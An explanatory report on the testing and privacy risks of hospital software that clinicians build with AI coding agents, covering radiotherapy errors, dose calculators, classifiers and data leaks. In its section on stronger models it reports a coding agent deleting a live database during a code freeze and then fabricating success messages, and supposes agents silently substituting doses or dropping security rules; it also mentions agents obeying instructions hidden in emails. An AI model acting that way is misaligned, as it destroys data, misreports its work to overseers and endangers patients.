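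The department could have found the error in 1995, when it began to measure the radiation that patients received. The readings did not match the calculated doses. Staff concluded that the measuring device was wrongly configured, and introduced a standard correction that made its readings roughly match the program's. The overdoses continued for another five years. The department corrected the formula in July 2000, but nobody identified the affected patients until 2007, when investigators reviewing old files saw that one patient's dose setting had changed partway through treatment for no apparent reason.

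Bourguignon concluded that home-made software can be dangerous even when its creators use it. The recommended response was closer supervision, with quality assurance and enough physicists. The regulator published a quality guide for radiotherapy in 2009. IRSN wanted hospitals to use only validated and locked software for treatment protocols and to check doses with independent software as well as by measurement.

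Neither case shows how often in-house programs fail. Both are known because somebody eventually found the error, and nobody has counted the programs that ran for years without harming anyone. Software from outside suppliers doesn't guarantee safety either, as the 2004–05 accident shows; ASN links ten deaths to it. But an outside supplier can sometimes find an error by comparing hospitals, which isn't possible for a program that exists in only one department. Bourguignon recounts that in Toulouse, the manufacturer of a radiotherapy machine raised the alarm over a different error because the hospital's calibration figures did not match those of similar machines elsewhere.

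### What AI changes

The most obvious change is that staff can now build software much faster. The VA's programmers spent years on their system, and the VA took another five years to impose proper release checks. A clinician with a coding agent can finish a small tool in an afternoon, so a hospital that took five years to organise its checks could have many tools in use by then.

AI also lets more people build hospital software. The VA programmers were a small group who held weekly conference calls and shared their basic routines. Spreadsheets had already let people without programming skills build some tools, but with a coding agent they can also build databases, web pages and connections to the patient record. These builders may never hear of one another, so two wards could each make a kidney dose calculator with different thresholds. The hospital would then have differing versions of the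 same tool, as the VA did on a larger scale with its 130 versions of VistA.

The greatest difference is that many builders now cannot read their own code. Sheffield's fault took 37 minutes to fix because one of the people who wrote the program twelve years earlier could still be reached and understood it. The nurse who had an agent write Tool B could not do the same, though the agent might well find such a fault just as quickly once somebody asked it to look. In Sheffield, however, almost five months passed before anybody asked, and at Épinal staff adjusted the measurements to agree with the program. Builders who cannot check their code have even more reason to take a colleague's complaint or a mismatched reading seriously, because it may be the only sign of an error.

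## How do these tools go wrong, and what testing would catch it?

Alqheedan and Alzughaibi found no reports linking patient harm to a vibe-coded clinical tool in the academic literature or in MAUDE, the US Food and Drug Administration's database of problems with medical devices. They think the most likely reason is that the practice is so new. Harm could also be going unreported, because a nurse who gets a wrong dose from a calculator the hospital doesn't know about has no product or manufacturer to name on a report form. The evidence on how these tools fail therefore comes from experiments with similar software, builders' own accounts and arithmetic.

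### Blank boxes, wrong units and edge cases

Tool B, the kidney dose calculator, uses the Cockcroft-Gault formula. It estimates creatinine clearance, the millilitres of blood that the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL), times 0.85 for a woman

For an 80-year-old woman who weighs 45 kg and has a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL, the Cockcroft-Gault formula gives a creatinine clearance of about 32 mL/min ((140 − 80) × 45 ÷ (72 × 1.0) × 0.85, where 0.85 is the factor for women).

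Now suppose nobody has weighed her yet and the nurse leaves the weight box empty. A well-made program would not give a result. But the coding agent may have put in 70 kg, a common textbook figure for an adult, to keep the program from stopping with an error. Programmers call a value like this a silent default. The result is then about 50 mL/min, which is ordinary for a woman of 80, so nothing looks wrong. If the ward's dosing table halves a drug's dose below 40 mL/min, she gets twice the dose she should.

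Wrong units can do the same. Many laboratories report creatinine in micromoles per litre, where 1.0 mg/dL becomes about 88. Typing 88 into a box that expects mg/dL gives a clearance of 0.4, which no nurse would believe. Entering her weight in pounds is more dangerous, because 99 instead of 45 gives a clearance of about 70, which could easily pass for a healthy old woman's.

Other errors appear only in borderline cases the builder didn't anticipate. The result for 70 kg is 49.6 before rounding. If one row of the dosing table covers "30 to 49" and the next "50 and above", 49.6 falls in neither, and the dose depends on whether the program rounds before it looks up the row. Even correct code can give a misleading answer, for instance when a patient's kidneys are failing so fast that a single creatinine value is already out of date.

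Beginners tend to miss unusual cases. *I Built It Instead* (Paterson, 2026) describes how Paterson, who did not know how to program, used Claude Code to make a fasting timer that produces a spreadsheet Paterson's cardiologist reads. Paterson observes that a beginner builds and tests only the "happy path", the programmers' term for the sequence in which everything works. A timer that subtracts one clock time from another, for example, works every day until the night the clocks change, when it is an hour out.

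Tool B is easy to test because the same inputs always give the same answer. Somebody other than the nurse, ideally a pharmacist, could list a few dozen cases: ordinary patients, values at, above and below each threshold, each box left blank in turn, and each value in the wrong unit. The pharmacist should write down the right answers before running the program, including the cases where it should refuse to answer, so that nobody adjusts them to match its output, as staff at Épinal did with their measurements. The nurse should keep the list and run it again after every change, because Ong and colleagues warn that a vague, sweeping instruction to the AI can alter other parts of the program.

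Some published tools have had even less testing. Kaustav Bera, a radiology fellow in Cleveland, and colleagues vibe-coded five tools, including one that looks up whether a patient can safely receive contrast, the dye that makes scans clearer. According to Carey's *Imaging fellow tries vibe coding to solve radiology challenges*, they cautioned that nobody had checked the tools thoroughly for errors, and Bera advises using such tools only in research, not for diagnosis.

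Healthy Debate fairly points out, in the builders' favour, that open-source medical calculators once raised similar worries and many are now standard. But a public calculator has thousands of users who might notice a mistake, while Tool B is used on only one ward, much as Sheffield's screening program was used in only one laboratory.

### Invented and missing content

Tool A, which drafts discharge letters, uses a language model that may mention a drug the patient never took or leave out one that matters. The letter will read just as smoothly with these errors, and no list of test cases would fully cover them.

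Two recent studies give an idea of how often this happens. In the larger one, which Loading Dose AI's *The demo works. That's the easy part* (2026) summarises, Goldsmith and colleagues had 12 resident physicians at five London hospitals review 1,294 discharge summaries. GPT-4o mini had drafted about half and clinicians the rest, and the reviewers did not know which were which. They flagged unsupported statements in 6.0% of reviews of AI drafts and 6.9% of reviews of clinicians' summaries, and omissions in 23.5% and 39.8% respectively. By contrast, in a smaller Mayo Clinic study of 50 cardiology admissions, AI accounts scored 0.84 points lower than clinicians' for completeness on a ten-point scale. Neither study tested drafts in live use, and the London reviewers may have guessed the source because the AI drafts were much longer. Still, the letters that Tool A would replace clearly have faults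 of their own.

Suppose the junior doctor compares 50 of Tool A's letters with the patients' notes and finds no errors. The tool could still have an error rate of 5.8%, or about 12 bad letters in every 200. If the true error rate is p, the chance of 50 clean letters is (1 − p)^50, which falls to 5% when p is 5.8%. Statisticians call this value of p the 95% upper bound. A tool that made unsupported statements at the London rate would pass such a test about one time in 22.

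If a test finds no errors, the highest plausible error rate is roughly three divided by the number of cases checked. To show that the error rate is below 0.1%, the doctor would need about 3,000 letters without an error, far more than one person on a ward could check. A test small enough for one doctor can reveal a bad tool, but it can't justify sending letters that nobody has read.

The choice of letters also matters, because fifty short, simple admissions would reveal little about long ones. In a commentary on the London study, Melanie Molina points out that a draft would help most with long, fragmented admissions, but those drafts are also the hardest to verify. An ordinary program could do part of the checking by comparing the drugs in every letter with those in the record and stopping the letter if they differ.

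### Why a good test result can mislead a laboratory

Tool C, the classifier that flags possible blood cancer, shows how a test set can make a tool look better than it is even when the code has no errors. Suppose it has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of samples with cancer, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it leaves 95% of samples without cancer unflagged.

Suppose a laboratory scientist builds a classifier to flag samples from patients with cancer and tests it on 1,000 old samples, half of them from such patients. It flags 450 of the 500 cancer samples and 25 of the 500 others, so 95% of its flags are right. But if only 2% of the samples that arrive each day come from patients with cancer, 10,000 of them will include 200 cancer samples and 9,800 others. At the same error rates, the classifier will flag 180 of the cancer samples and 490 of the others, and only 27% of its flags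 will be right.

Whether 27% is good enough depends on what the flags are for. Having a specialist look at 670 samples first to find 180 cancers may be an excellent use of time, but telling 670 patients that they might have cancer would be indefensible. The 20 missed cancers are also a concern, because those samples now wait behind the flagged ones and may be examined later than they used to be.

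Testing on ordinary daily samples gives the realistic figure, but it requires many samples. A run of 1,000 would contain only about 20 cancers. If the classifier found 18, its measured sensitivity would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 99%. A subgroup such as patients under 40 might have one or two cancers in the whole run.

### Changes after the tool goes into use

A tool that passed its tests in March can fail in June even if its builder hasn't changed it. Tool A depends on a model that an outside company runs, and if the company replaces that model, the junior doctor's 50 letters are evidence only about the old version. The doctor can often ask for a fixed, dated version of the model, but this only postpones the problem because companies eventually retire old versions.

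Tool C doesn't change by itself, but the blood measurements it receives might. The laboratory could buy a new analyser that measures red cells as slightly larger, or the hospital could open a cancer clinic and send far more samples from sick patients. Engineers call this drift. Tool B can similarly go out of date when the dosing advice changes.

Counting the samples a tool flags is an easy way to watch for drift. Tool C should flag about 6.7% of samples, so a month at 10% would be a reason to investigate. In Sheffield, a nurse at another hospital noticed by eye that too few high-risk results were coming back. A chart of the weekly share of high-risk results might have shown the shortfall in January instead of May.

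Counting flagged samples can miss a large drop in sensitivity. If Tool C's sensitivity fell from 90% to 50%, it would miss five times as many cancers, but the share of samples it flags would only fall from 6.7% to 5.9%, because most flags are false alarms. The laboratory therefore also has to follow up some of the unflagged samples.

### Trusting users and builders who cannot explain the code

Hospitals often rely on a clinician to catch a tool's mistakes. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, suggests that clinicians catch fewer of them than one would hope. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. For half of the physicians, Ihsan Qazi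 and colleagues planted serious errors in three of the suggestions. One recommended the wrong neurological diagnosis and cited a muscle test that the physicians had never seen.

In *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, Bihorac (2026) reports that the physicians given the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. Bihorac notes that everyone took the course, so the trial could not measure how much it helped. Bihorac also describes a 2023 study in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered the accuracy of 457 US clinicians by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to restore their accuracy.

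These were written cases, and a doctor may read a letter about a known patient more carefully. But having a doctor sign every letter is a safeguard only if the doctor notices errors. A hospital could measure this by planting a wrong drug in ten of Tool A's test letters and counting how many the signing doctors catch.

The builder is a weak check too if nobody has read the code. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi use the term "comprehension abdication" for putting into use a tool one cannot explain, which is more dangerous when the builder feels sure of the result. They cite a 2023 experiment on programming tasks where security mattered. People with an AI assistant left more weaknesses in their code than the comparison group did, but thought their work was safer. They also cite a 2025 trial in which 16 experienced programmers believed early-2025 AI tools had made them 20% faster, when they had become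 19% slower. Both studies used tools that are now old, and neither included clinicians, but people probably still judge their own AI-assisted work badly.

Alqheedan and Alzughaibi would measure the problem by the share of the code that the responsible clinician can explain at a review. A reviewer might ask the nurse where Tool B reads the weight and what it does if the weight is missing. Passing the pharmacist's tests partly makes up for not understanding the code, but a builder who doesn't know that the program contains a default won't think to test it.

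They also distinguish abdication from "comprehension debt", the work of understanding AI-written code later, because a debt can be repaid. That distinction seems too sharp, since an engineer, or the nurse with a coding agent's help, could go through Tool B line by line next month. The danger is to the patients it doses before then.

### A sound order of testing

Most of these failures have a test that would catch them, provided that the tests come in a sensible order:

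1. **Write down the intended use.** AI Engineer recommends specifying the task, users, patients, setting, available information, output, permitted actions and exclusions. For Tool B this could be half a page, stating among other things that it is for adults with stable kidney function. Exclusions follow from the evidence: a 2024 study of a telephone assistant for follow-up after cataract surgery left out people who did not speak English or had hearing or cognitive difficulties, so it cannot show that the assistant suits them.
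2. **Test it on independent local cases.** The cases should come from the hospital that will use the tool, and the builder should not have used them to make it. Someone else should decide the right answers. For Tool C, no patient should have samples in both the training and the test data, or the classifier will seem better than it is.
3. **Check subgroups separately.** Tool B needs very light and very heavy patients, and Tool A needs long admissions. An average over everyone can hide a group for whom the tool fails badly.
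4. **Run a silent trial.** The tool processes live cases for some weeks while its output stays hidden from the people giving care. This reveals the real mix of patients, missing values and odd formats without putting anyone at risk.
5. **Monitor it in use.** A named person tracks errors, complaints and simple counts such as the share of flagged samples, and has agreed in advance when to switch the tool off.
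6. **Retest after every change.** This includes a new version of the model, a new laboratory analyser and a one-line correction to the code.

Some tools take much longer to test than others. Tool B might need an afternoon for its test cases and two weeks of silent running, while collecting enough cancer cases to test Tool C could take months. Laboratories also have legal duties to validate their tests. Security flaws in the code need separate tests, because none of these steps check for them.

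### The laser surgery nomogram

The laser eye surgery formula is the most thoroughly tested staff-built tool described so far. *Codeless Development of a Customized SMILE Nomogram Using a Large Language Model* (Jun, Ryu and Yoo, 2025) describes its development for an operation in which a laser cuts a thin disc inside the cornea and the surgeon removes it to correct short sight. Before entering a patient's prescription into the laser, surgeons adjust it using a nomogram, a formula based on earlier results. Each centre needs its own nomogram because equipment and technique differ.

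Jun and colleagues used records of 1,268 eyes from 752 patients at one centre in Seoul. They asked ChatGPT-4 for formulas that predict three laser settings: sphere (the main correction), cylinder (the correction for astigmatism) and the diameter of the treated zone. Then they asked it to turn the formulas into a web page. They developed the formulas on 950 eyes and tested them on the other 318, keeping both eyes of each patient in the same group. Splitting them would have made the test too easy, because a person's two eyes are so alike.

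Repeating the statistics in two conventional programs, R and SPSS, gave almost the same accuracy, which is convincing evidence that ChatGPT had not invented its formula. For sphere, ChatGPT's formula was off by 0.31 dioptres on average, against 0.43 for a simple published rule.

The cylinder result is less convincing. Jun and colleagues write that the simple rule was significantly less accurate here too, but their summary table gives it the smaller average error, 0.18 dioptres against 0.25. The mean and spread in the text also imply a root mean square error of about 0.45 dioptres for the simple rule, whereas the table gives 0.24. It is also unclear whether ChatGPT did the calculations. The methods section says that ChatGPT was not used to compute directly on patient-level data, but the dataset was attached to the first prompt as a file, and the results section describes ChatGPT running the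 regression.

The web page has a design problem that no regression would reveal. In their last prompt, Jun and colleagues asked ChatGPT to pick a random patient from the data and use that patient's measurements as the starting values in the boxes. A surgeon who overlooks one box would get settings calculated from two patients' measurements. The box for the direction of astigmatism takes only 0 or 1. In the SPSS version of the formula, the wrong choice shifts the cylinder setting by 0.156 dioptres, probably too little to look odd. Jun and colleagues recommend that the surgeon review and confirm the settings by hand, but starting with empty boxes would be simpler and safer.

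The nomogram has a good independent test set but has been through little of the rest of the full testing sequence. Jun and colleagues sensibly limit its intended use by advising other centres to build their own version, but they put the calculator on a public web page. They report no separate results for subgroups, and only 30 of the test eyes had astigmatism in the less common direction. They ran the page in three browsers without errors but report no tests with blank boxes or wrong units. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi would require unit-error tests for this tool. There was no silent trial, although one would be easy to run. Researchers could calculate the settings for each new patient, hide them from the surgeon, and compare them with the surgeon's choice and the result six months later.

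When the model was changed to GPT-4o and given the same data, it selected the same variables and produced nearly identical formulas. The finished calculator contains no language model, so a model update cannot alter it.

Alqheedan and Alzughaibi call the nomogram "clinically validated", which seems too strong for a retrospective study of one centre's records. *Comparative Validation of a VISULYZE‐Based Nomogram for Predicting Visual Outcomes*, a later study of a different planning system, cites it only as evidence that codeless development is feasible, which is a better description.

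### The app built in one week

In November 2026, the newsletter Loading Dose AI highlighted an *NEJM AI* article by a cardiologist who had built a working patient app in a week with an AI coding tool and then described everything the demonstration had left out. The newsletter's opening summary names neither the cardiologist nor the app, but the details match postvisit.ai, which is almost certainly the app in question. Michał Nedoszytko, a cardiologist in Brussels, built it in seven days with Claude Code. He also discussed the difference between making software and making it safe on the journal's podcast, NEJM AI Grand Rounds, in the episode *Abridge’s Dr. Michal Nedoszytko on Physicians Who Build Software*.

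Postvisit.ai answers patients' questions after they see a doctor. With consent, it records the conversation with the doctor and adds the patient's documents, wearable data and clinical guidelines. If a patient asks whether a symptom could be a side effect of a heart drug, the question can go to the doctor, and a second model helps the doctor decide whether to reduce the dose. A wrong answer could therefore affect treatment.

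Nedoszytko told ReachMD, a medical broadcaster, that planning took two or three hours of discussion with Claude Code. This produced a requirements document covering who the users were, what the output should be and how to validate it. Claude Code then wrote a first version of the app in 40 minutes, and correcting its errors took a few more days. The app came third in a competition run by Anthropic, the company behind Claude, with 500 participants chosen from 13,000 applicants.

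The requirements document comes close to a written intended use, but Nedoszytko describes no independent test set, subgroup check or silent trial for the app. Nedoszytko says it "is not a production-ready program", because healthcare also demands privacy, data security, regulatory compliance and legal work. In ICT&health's *Doctors can now turn ideas into working AI tools in days* (2026), Nedoszytko adds that professional engineers still need to review such prototypes. Nedoszytko told ReachMD that software engineers can run a test, see it fail and write new code, while in medicine a tool must be shown to be safe for people before anyone relies on it.

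Nedoszytko's earlier product, which takes a patient's history before the visit, suggests how much work remains. It took years to reach several countries and about 100,000 consultations, and when a Belgian hospital piloted it, the data protection officer asked questions almost immediately. Nedoszytko is still working on a study of whether it improves care.

Nedoszytko has written software for more than 20 years, which is not typical of clinicians. A nurse without that experience could build an equally impressive demo in a week without knowing what was missing. A course at the Harvard Chan School aims to produce "leaders who won't be fooled by a demo", which may be a more realistic goal for most hospitals than teaching every clinician to code.

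### Would stronger models solve the problem?

Many of the experiments above used models that are now well out of date, so a builder could argue, with some justification, that the problem is going away as models improve. Claude Code handled the clock change, which Paterson had not thought of. It stored the times in a form that the change could not affect, and tested a fast across that night to confirm that it came out as 17 hours and not 16. Nedoszytko describes a marked jump in what coding agents could do around December 2025, and they have improved a good deal since. A current agent might well make Tool B reject a blank weight without being asked.

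But some failures aren't caused by poor code. Tool C's flags are right 27% of the time because cancer is rare, and better code would raise that figure only if it made the classifier more accurate. An agent also won't account for the fact that one ward weighs patients in pounds, or that the pharmacy changed its dosing table last week, unless somebody gives it that information.

Coding agents also do not always report what went wrong. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi cite a 2025 case outside healthcare in which an agent deleted a company's live database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change, and then produced made-up records and messages reporting success. Current agents may report failures more reliably, but a builder who cannot read the code has little way to check whether they do.

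Unreported failures are a particular problem for clinicians. If the nurse asks an agent to build Tool B from the hospital's dosing table and the file will not open, the agent may fill in doses from its training without mentioning the file. The nurse then gets a calculator that runs perfectly but has the wrong table, and would not notice the error, though an engineer would probably spot it in the code.

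Better models may also make people less careful. If a tool makes an error in one letter out of ten, the doctor keeps checking each one, but if the rate is one in a thousand, the doctor may stop reading closely. Showing that the rate is that low takes about 3,000 letters without an error. Builders may also attempt more ambitious tools. It is very unlikely that Nedoszytko's app could have been built in a week a few years ago.

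*Coding is NOT solved* (Ewerlöf, 2026) argues that nobody can hand over their understanding to an AI and still properly own the result. Ewerlöf accepts that people need not read the code of a proof of concept or of software for their own use, but a calculator that a whole ward relies on is neither. Even Anthropic (2026), which sells Claude Code, advertised a conference session on Nedoszytko's tools as explaining "why engineers matter more, not less".

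Stronger models make testing much less work. An agent can write dozens of edge cases for Tool B in minutes and run them after every change, so lack of time is no longer much of an excuse for skipping them. The correct answers still have to come from another source, such as a pharmacist with the current dosing table. If the agent misread the table when it wrote the program, it could easily misread it the same way when it writes the tests, and every test would pass despite the error.

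## How do they expose patient data?

Checking a tool's answers does not reveal who else can read its data. Tool B, the kidney dose calculator, could pass all of the pharmacist's test cases even if anyone on the internet could open its patient records. The nurse would probably not notice, because the calculator would still work normally.

A program that runs on one ward computer and stores nothing has little to leak. The risk grows once staff put a tool on the web or let it store patient data. Healthy Debate takes the strict view that vibe-coded tools must never process identifiable health information, which would rule out Tool A, the discharge letter drafter. It also warns that even an app running entirely in the browser can store data insecurely. On a shared ward computer, the next person to open the browser might see the last patient's results.

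### From the browser to the logs

Suppose the nurse asks a coding agent to turn Tool B into a website with a login page so other wards can use it. The website saves each result with the patient's record number. It also has a button that prompts a language model to write a short note for the chart.

The login page may not protect the data. A browser downloads a web page and runs its code on the visitor's computer. If the agent put the password check in that code, a visitor can skip it by sending a request straight to the database, whose address is also in the page. A check works only if it runs somewhere the visitor cannot alter, such as a server or the database itself. The nurse cannot tell by using the website which kind of check it has, since both reject a wrong password.

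Many small web apps let the page talk to the database directly. This is a legitimate design, but it depends on database rules that say which rows each user may read or change (row-level security). In some database services, a new table can have no such rules until somebody adds them. Missing rules cause no error, so a builder who forgets this step may not notice that the table is open. Rules can also be removed later. If a rule is too strict, the website shows an error, and when a nurse reports it to the agent, the quickest repair is to drop the rule.

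Tools can also expose data through keys, the long passwords that programs use to identify themselves to one another. Some database keys are meant to be public and do no harm if the database's access rules are in place. Others override every rule. Keys for AI models are also sensitive, because each use is billed to the key's owner. If the agent writes a secret key into the page, anyone can copy it using the browser's developer tools. Deleting the key from the code afterwards is not enough because older copies still contain it, so the owner has to cancel it and get a new one.

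When a doctor uses one of these tools to write a chart note, the patient's details go to the company that runs the language model. Encrypting the connection doesn't prevent this, since the text has to be decrypted for the model to process it. Depending on the account's terms, the company may keep the text for weeks or train later models on it. Recordings of appointments are more sensitive than lab results such as creatinine values, because they contain the patient's voice and anything either person mentioned, perhaps about a relative. Identifying details are also hard to remove from audio.

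Data can also reach an AI company while the nurse is still building the tool. The original Tool B had no AI in it, but if it gives an odd result for a real patient, the nurse would naturally show the agent that patient's data and ask what went wrong. The agent then sends the data to the model's provider. Building and debugging with made-up patients avoids this.

An AI agent looking for a fault will often make the program log everything it receives, and those logs are easy to forget and can stay on a hosting company's server long after the fault is fixed. The conversation with the AI is also a record. Physicians Practice (2026) notes that users can delete their ChatGPT histories, but this doesn't necessarily remove every copy the company holds. It also cites *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal case in which Judge Rakoff ruled that AI-generated material was open to disclosure because sharing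 information with the AI had waived any legal privilege. The ruling was not about medical records, but it is a reason not to assume that conversations with a chatbot are private.

### Invented packages and borrowed logins

Agents can also expose patient data through packages, the ready-made pieces of code from public collections that most programs rely on. A model sometimes recommends a package that does not exist, under a plausible name. Normally the installation fails, but an attacker who notices the invented name can register a malicious package under it. Once installed, the package's code runs with access to whatever the tool can reach.

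In 2024 Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 code samples and found that 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Many of the invented names came up repeatedly, which makes them worth registering for an attacker. Those models are now old, and an agent that installs packages itself will detect when one is missing, but it may not detect that a stranger has registered the name.

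The other weakness is the login. An agent that fetches creatinine values through the nurse's own account can open every record the nurse can, though it needs only one number per patient. The hospital's access log will record all of this activity under the nurse's name, so a privacy officer cannot easily distinguish what the nurse read from what the agent read. An agent that reads letters or emails could also follow instructions hidden in them. A separate account that can read only creatinine values would limit the damage, but usually only the IT department can create one, and the nurse would have to reveal the tool to ask for it.

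### A patient system with no access control

The best-documented case of a staff-built tool exposing patient data comes from one witness, a Swiss developer who was a patient of the practice that built it. In *An AI Vibe Coding Horror Story*, Brunner (2026) describes arriving for an appointment and hearing about a video on how easily anyone can now make software with AI. The video had given someone at the practice the idea of building its own patient management system instead of using a proven product.

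widal, in *Vibe Coding doesn't democratize software engineering*, a commentary on the case, sets out what happened next. The builder used a coding agent to make the system, imported all of the practice's patient data, and published the result on the open internet. The builder also added a feature that sent audio recordings of appointments to two AI services, which returned automatic summaries.

After thirty minutes of looking around in the system, Brunner could read and change every patient record. The whole application was a single HTML file, which a browser downloads to show a web page. It stored the records in a managed database, which an outside company hosts and maintains, with no access control. Any login check in the HTML file would have run on the visitor's computer, so it could not have protected the records.

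Letting strangers change records is arguably worse than letting them read them. A stranger could have deleted an allergy from a patient's record, and the next prescriber would have had no reason to doubt it. It would also be hard to show afterwards that nobody had tampered with a database this open.

Brunner does not name the practice, so outsiders cannot check the account, but it is plausible. Brunner develops software for a living and could recognise the faults, each of which is a common mistake in web development. One case cannot show how often this happens. The system also differs from most such tools in hospitals, because a small practice may have no IT department to bypass, and the person who built it may well have been entitled to choose the practice's software.

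A GDPR-compliant server like the one Nassehi used for the Norwegian chatbot would not have fixed the flaw Brunner found, because a compliant server can still run an application that lets anyone retrieve its records.

### A scan of 380,000 public apps

RedAccess, an Israeli security company, measured exposure more broadly while studying shadow AI for its customers. In May 2026 it reported about 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other assets made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. Press accounts of what RedAccess found in them differ. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reported that about 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data. SOFX's *RedAccess Finds 5,000 Vibe-Coded Apps Leaking Corporate and Medical Data* (2026) reported that more than 5,000 had no authentication (no check on who was visiting) and that close to 2,000 appeared to expose real private data.

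The second version is probably more accurate, because it agrees with Hill's *A scan of 380,000 vibe-coded apps found thousands with no authentication*, which reports that roughly 40% of the unprotected apps had sensitive data. That is about 2,000 of the 5,000 unprotected apps, or about one in 190 of all the apps RedAccess examined.

The share could be far higher among apps that hold patient data, because the 380,000 presumably include a great many ordinary websites that their owners wanted the public to see. The scan cannot show that share. RedAccess has an interest in alarming results, but Axios and WIRED each checked several of the exposed apps independently.

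At least two of the apps were built for healthcare providers. According to devtake, a technology site, one for a hospital contained patients' complaints and summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, and one for a children's care facility contained patient conversations. Anyone with the address could open them, and Google had indexed both. It isn't clear who made either app, so staff may not have built them.

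Some owners may have published their apps without meaning to. Researchers told Axios that some of the building tools made apps public unless the user changed the setting. A nurse who has just got a calculator working might not know to check that setting, as a professional developer would, and might assume that only people who receive the link can find the app.

A count of apps without a login would also miss systems that have a login page but leave the database behind it open. Semafor reported in 2025 that Replit employees had scanned 1,645 apps made with its competitor Lovable for this fault, and that 170, about one in ten, let anyone read information about their users. The figure is old and came from a rival, but it is much higher than one in 190, perhaps because the scan tested what data could be read from the database.

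Staff could expose patient data through a home-made website even without AI. Becker's Hospital Review's *An employee of a California hospital accidentally leaks PHI* describes a website that an employee of John Muir Health in Walnut Creek made so that colleagues could discuss medical devices. It linked to an Excel file of patient information. The hospital learned of the link on March 22 and had the website taken down two days later. AI makes such a site quicker to build and easier to connect to a live database, which would expose new patients every day rather than only those already in a spreadsheet.

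### How often AI-written code is insecure

Researchers have measured security flaws in AI-written code since the first coding assistants appeared. In 2021 Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot 89 programming scenarios in which a careless answer would create a known type of weakness. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. In 2025 Veracode, which sells code-scanning software, gave more than 100 models 80 coding tasks and found security flaws in 45% of the results. Newer models wrote code that worked more often but was no safer.

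Neither figure applies directly to a tool that a nurse builds today. The researchers chose tasks that could be solved insecurely, so an ordinary program would have a smaller share of flawed code. Coding agents have also improved enormously since the 2021 study and a good deal since the 2025 one, and a current agent can review its own work for flaws if asked.

The percentages also leave out faults outside the application's code. In Brunner's case, the database had no access rules, which a scanner that reads only the code could not detect. An inspection therefore has to include the live system. For the web version of Tool B, someone from the security team could log out, request every row in the database, and see what comes back. This takes a few minutes, requires no understanding of the code, and would have exposed the fault that Brunner found.

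### Incidents of unapproved use

Most of the privacy incidents that hospitals have announced involve staff using an AI product rather than building a tool with one. But a builder who gives real patient data to a chatbot or coding agent exposes it in the same way.

The largest recent example is from Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore, where an employee uploaded a spreadsheet of patient data to a public AI tool that the hospital had not approved. The hospital discovered the upload in an internal review. Diaz (2026), in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI*, reports that the hospital offered credit monitoring.

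The spreadsheet covered admissions and treatment between May and September 2026. According to *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026), it may have included names, record numbers, dates, departments and medications, but no Social Security numbers or financial accounts. The hospital told the employee to delete the prompt, the conversation and the file, and also asked the AI company to delete the data. Credit monitoring seems a poor fit for this breach, since someone could more easily use a list of medications to embarrass a patient than to open a bank account.

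Approving a project does not prevent such uploads. Loma Linda University Health (2026) reported that someone inadvertently uploaded a patient file to an external AI platform on May 25, during a study its research ethics board had approved. The file may have contained record numbers, dates of birth and some details of orthopaedic care. A board that approves a study's purpose and consent forms may never see the software the researchers later choose for handling the data.

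These announcements probably cover only a small share of the exposures. The HIPAA Journal's *Healthcare Workers Violating Patient Privacy by Uploading Sensitive Data to GenAI* reports that Netskope found health workers routinely expose patient data through chatbots and personal cloud storage. Netskope sells software for detecting this, but it can also observe the traffic more directly than researchers can with a survey.

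### The uninvited note-taker in Ontario

The Ontario case from September 2024, in which an AI note-taker joined a meeting of liver specialists, also involved unapproved use. It is unusually well documented because the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario wrote to the hospital about it. The letter, *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), traces the breach to two ordinary lapses. A physician had joined the meeting group with a personal email address, against hospital policy, and the organiser did not remove that address when the physician left in June 2023, so invitations kept arriving in the physician's personal calendar.

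The physician's old access to the meetings caused no breach until the physician installed Otter.ai, a transcription service, on a personal device. Otter.ai found the meeting in the physician's calendar and joined it, then emailed a summary with a link to a transcript containing patients' names, diagnoses and treatment. Scassa notes in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that the AI agent attended even though the physician had not been to these meetings since leaving.

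The hospital could not confirm that all the data had been deleted. Of the 65 people on the recipient list, 53 confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it, but the former staff on the list did not confirm either. The hospital told the physician to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording, and the physician did not respond. The regulator said the hospital should have made that request itself, since it was responsible for the information. It also recommended that a host manually admit each participant to any online meeting about patients, and that the hospital check whether departing staff lose all their access.

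Among other measures, the hospital blocked Otter.ai and similar services on its network. The block would not have stopped this recording if the note-taker joined from outside the network, through the physician's own account.

Much of this applies to a staff-built tool. If Tool B runs from the nurse's personal account on an app-building platform, the hospital may be unable to delete the tool's database after the nurse leaves. It would then have to ask the nurse or the platform company to do it.

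### What HIPAA requires

In the United States, most HIPAA duties fall on the hospital or practice and the companies that work for it, not on the individual nurse. The hospital is therefore responsible for the patient data in Tool B even if it does not know the tool exists. The nurse risks discipline and, in serious cases, prosecution for knowingly disclosing patient data.

A hospital needs a business associate agreement with any outside company that handles its PHI. In this contract, the company accepts HIPAA's duties. Handling means creating, receiving, maintaining or transmitting the data, and according to Holland & Hart, a US law firm, a company that only stores the records is maintaining them even if it never looks at them. The web version of Tool B could therefore need three agreements, one each with the platform that runs the website, the database host and the AI company. Consumer accounts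 usually come without such an agreement. A company that signs one becomes directly answerable to the government and can face civil and criminal penalties.

A signed agreement makes it lawful to send the data but does not make the tool secure. Even if the practice in Brunner's story had been American and had signed agreements with every company involved, its open database would have violated HIPAA's requirement to restrict access. Physicians Practice advises including generative AI in the risk analysis that HIPAA requires, but a hospital can hardly analyse the risks of tools it doesn't know about.

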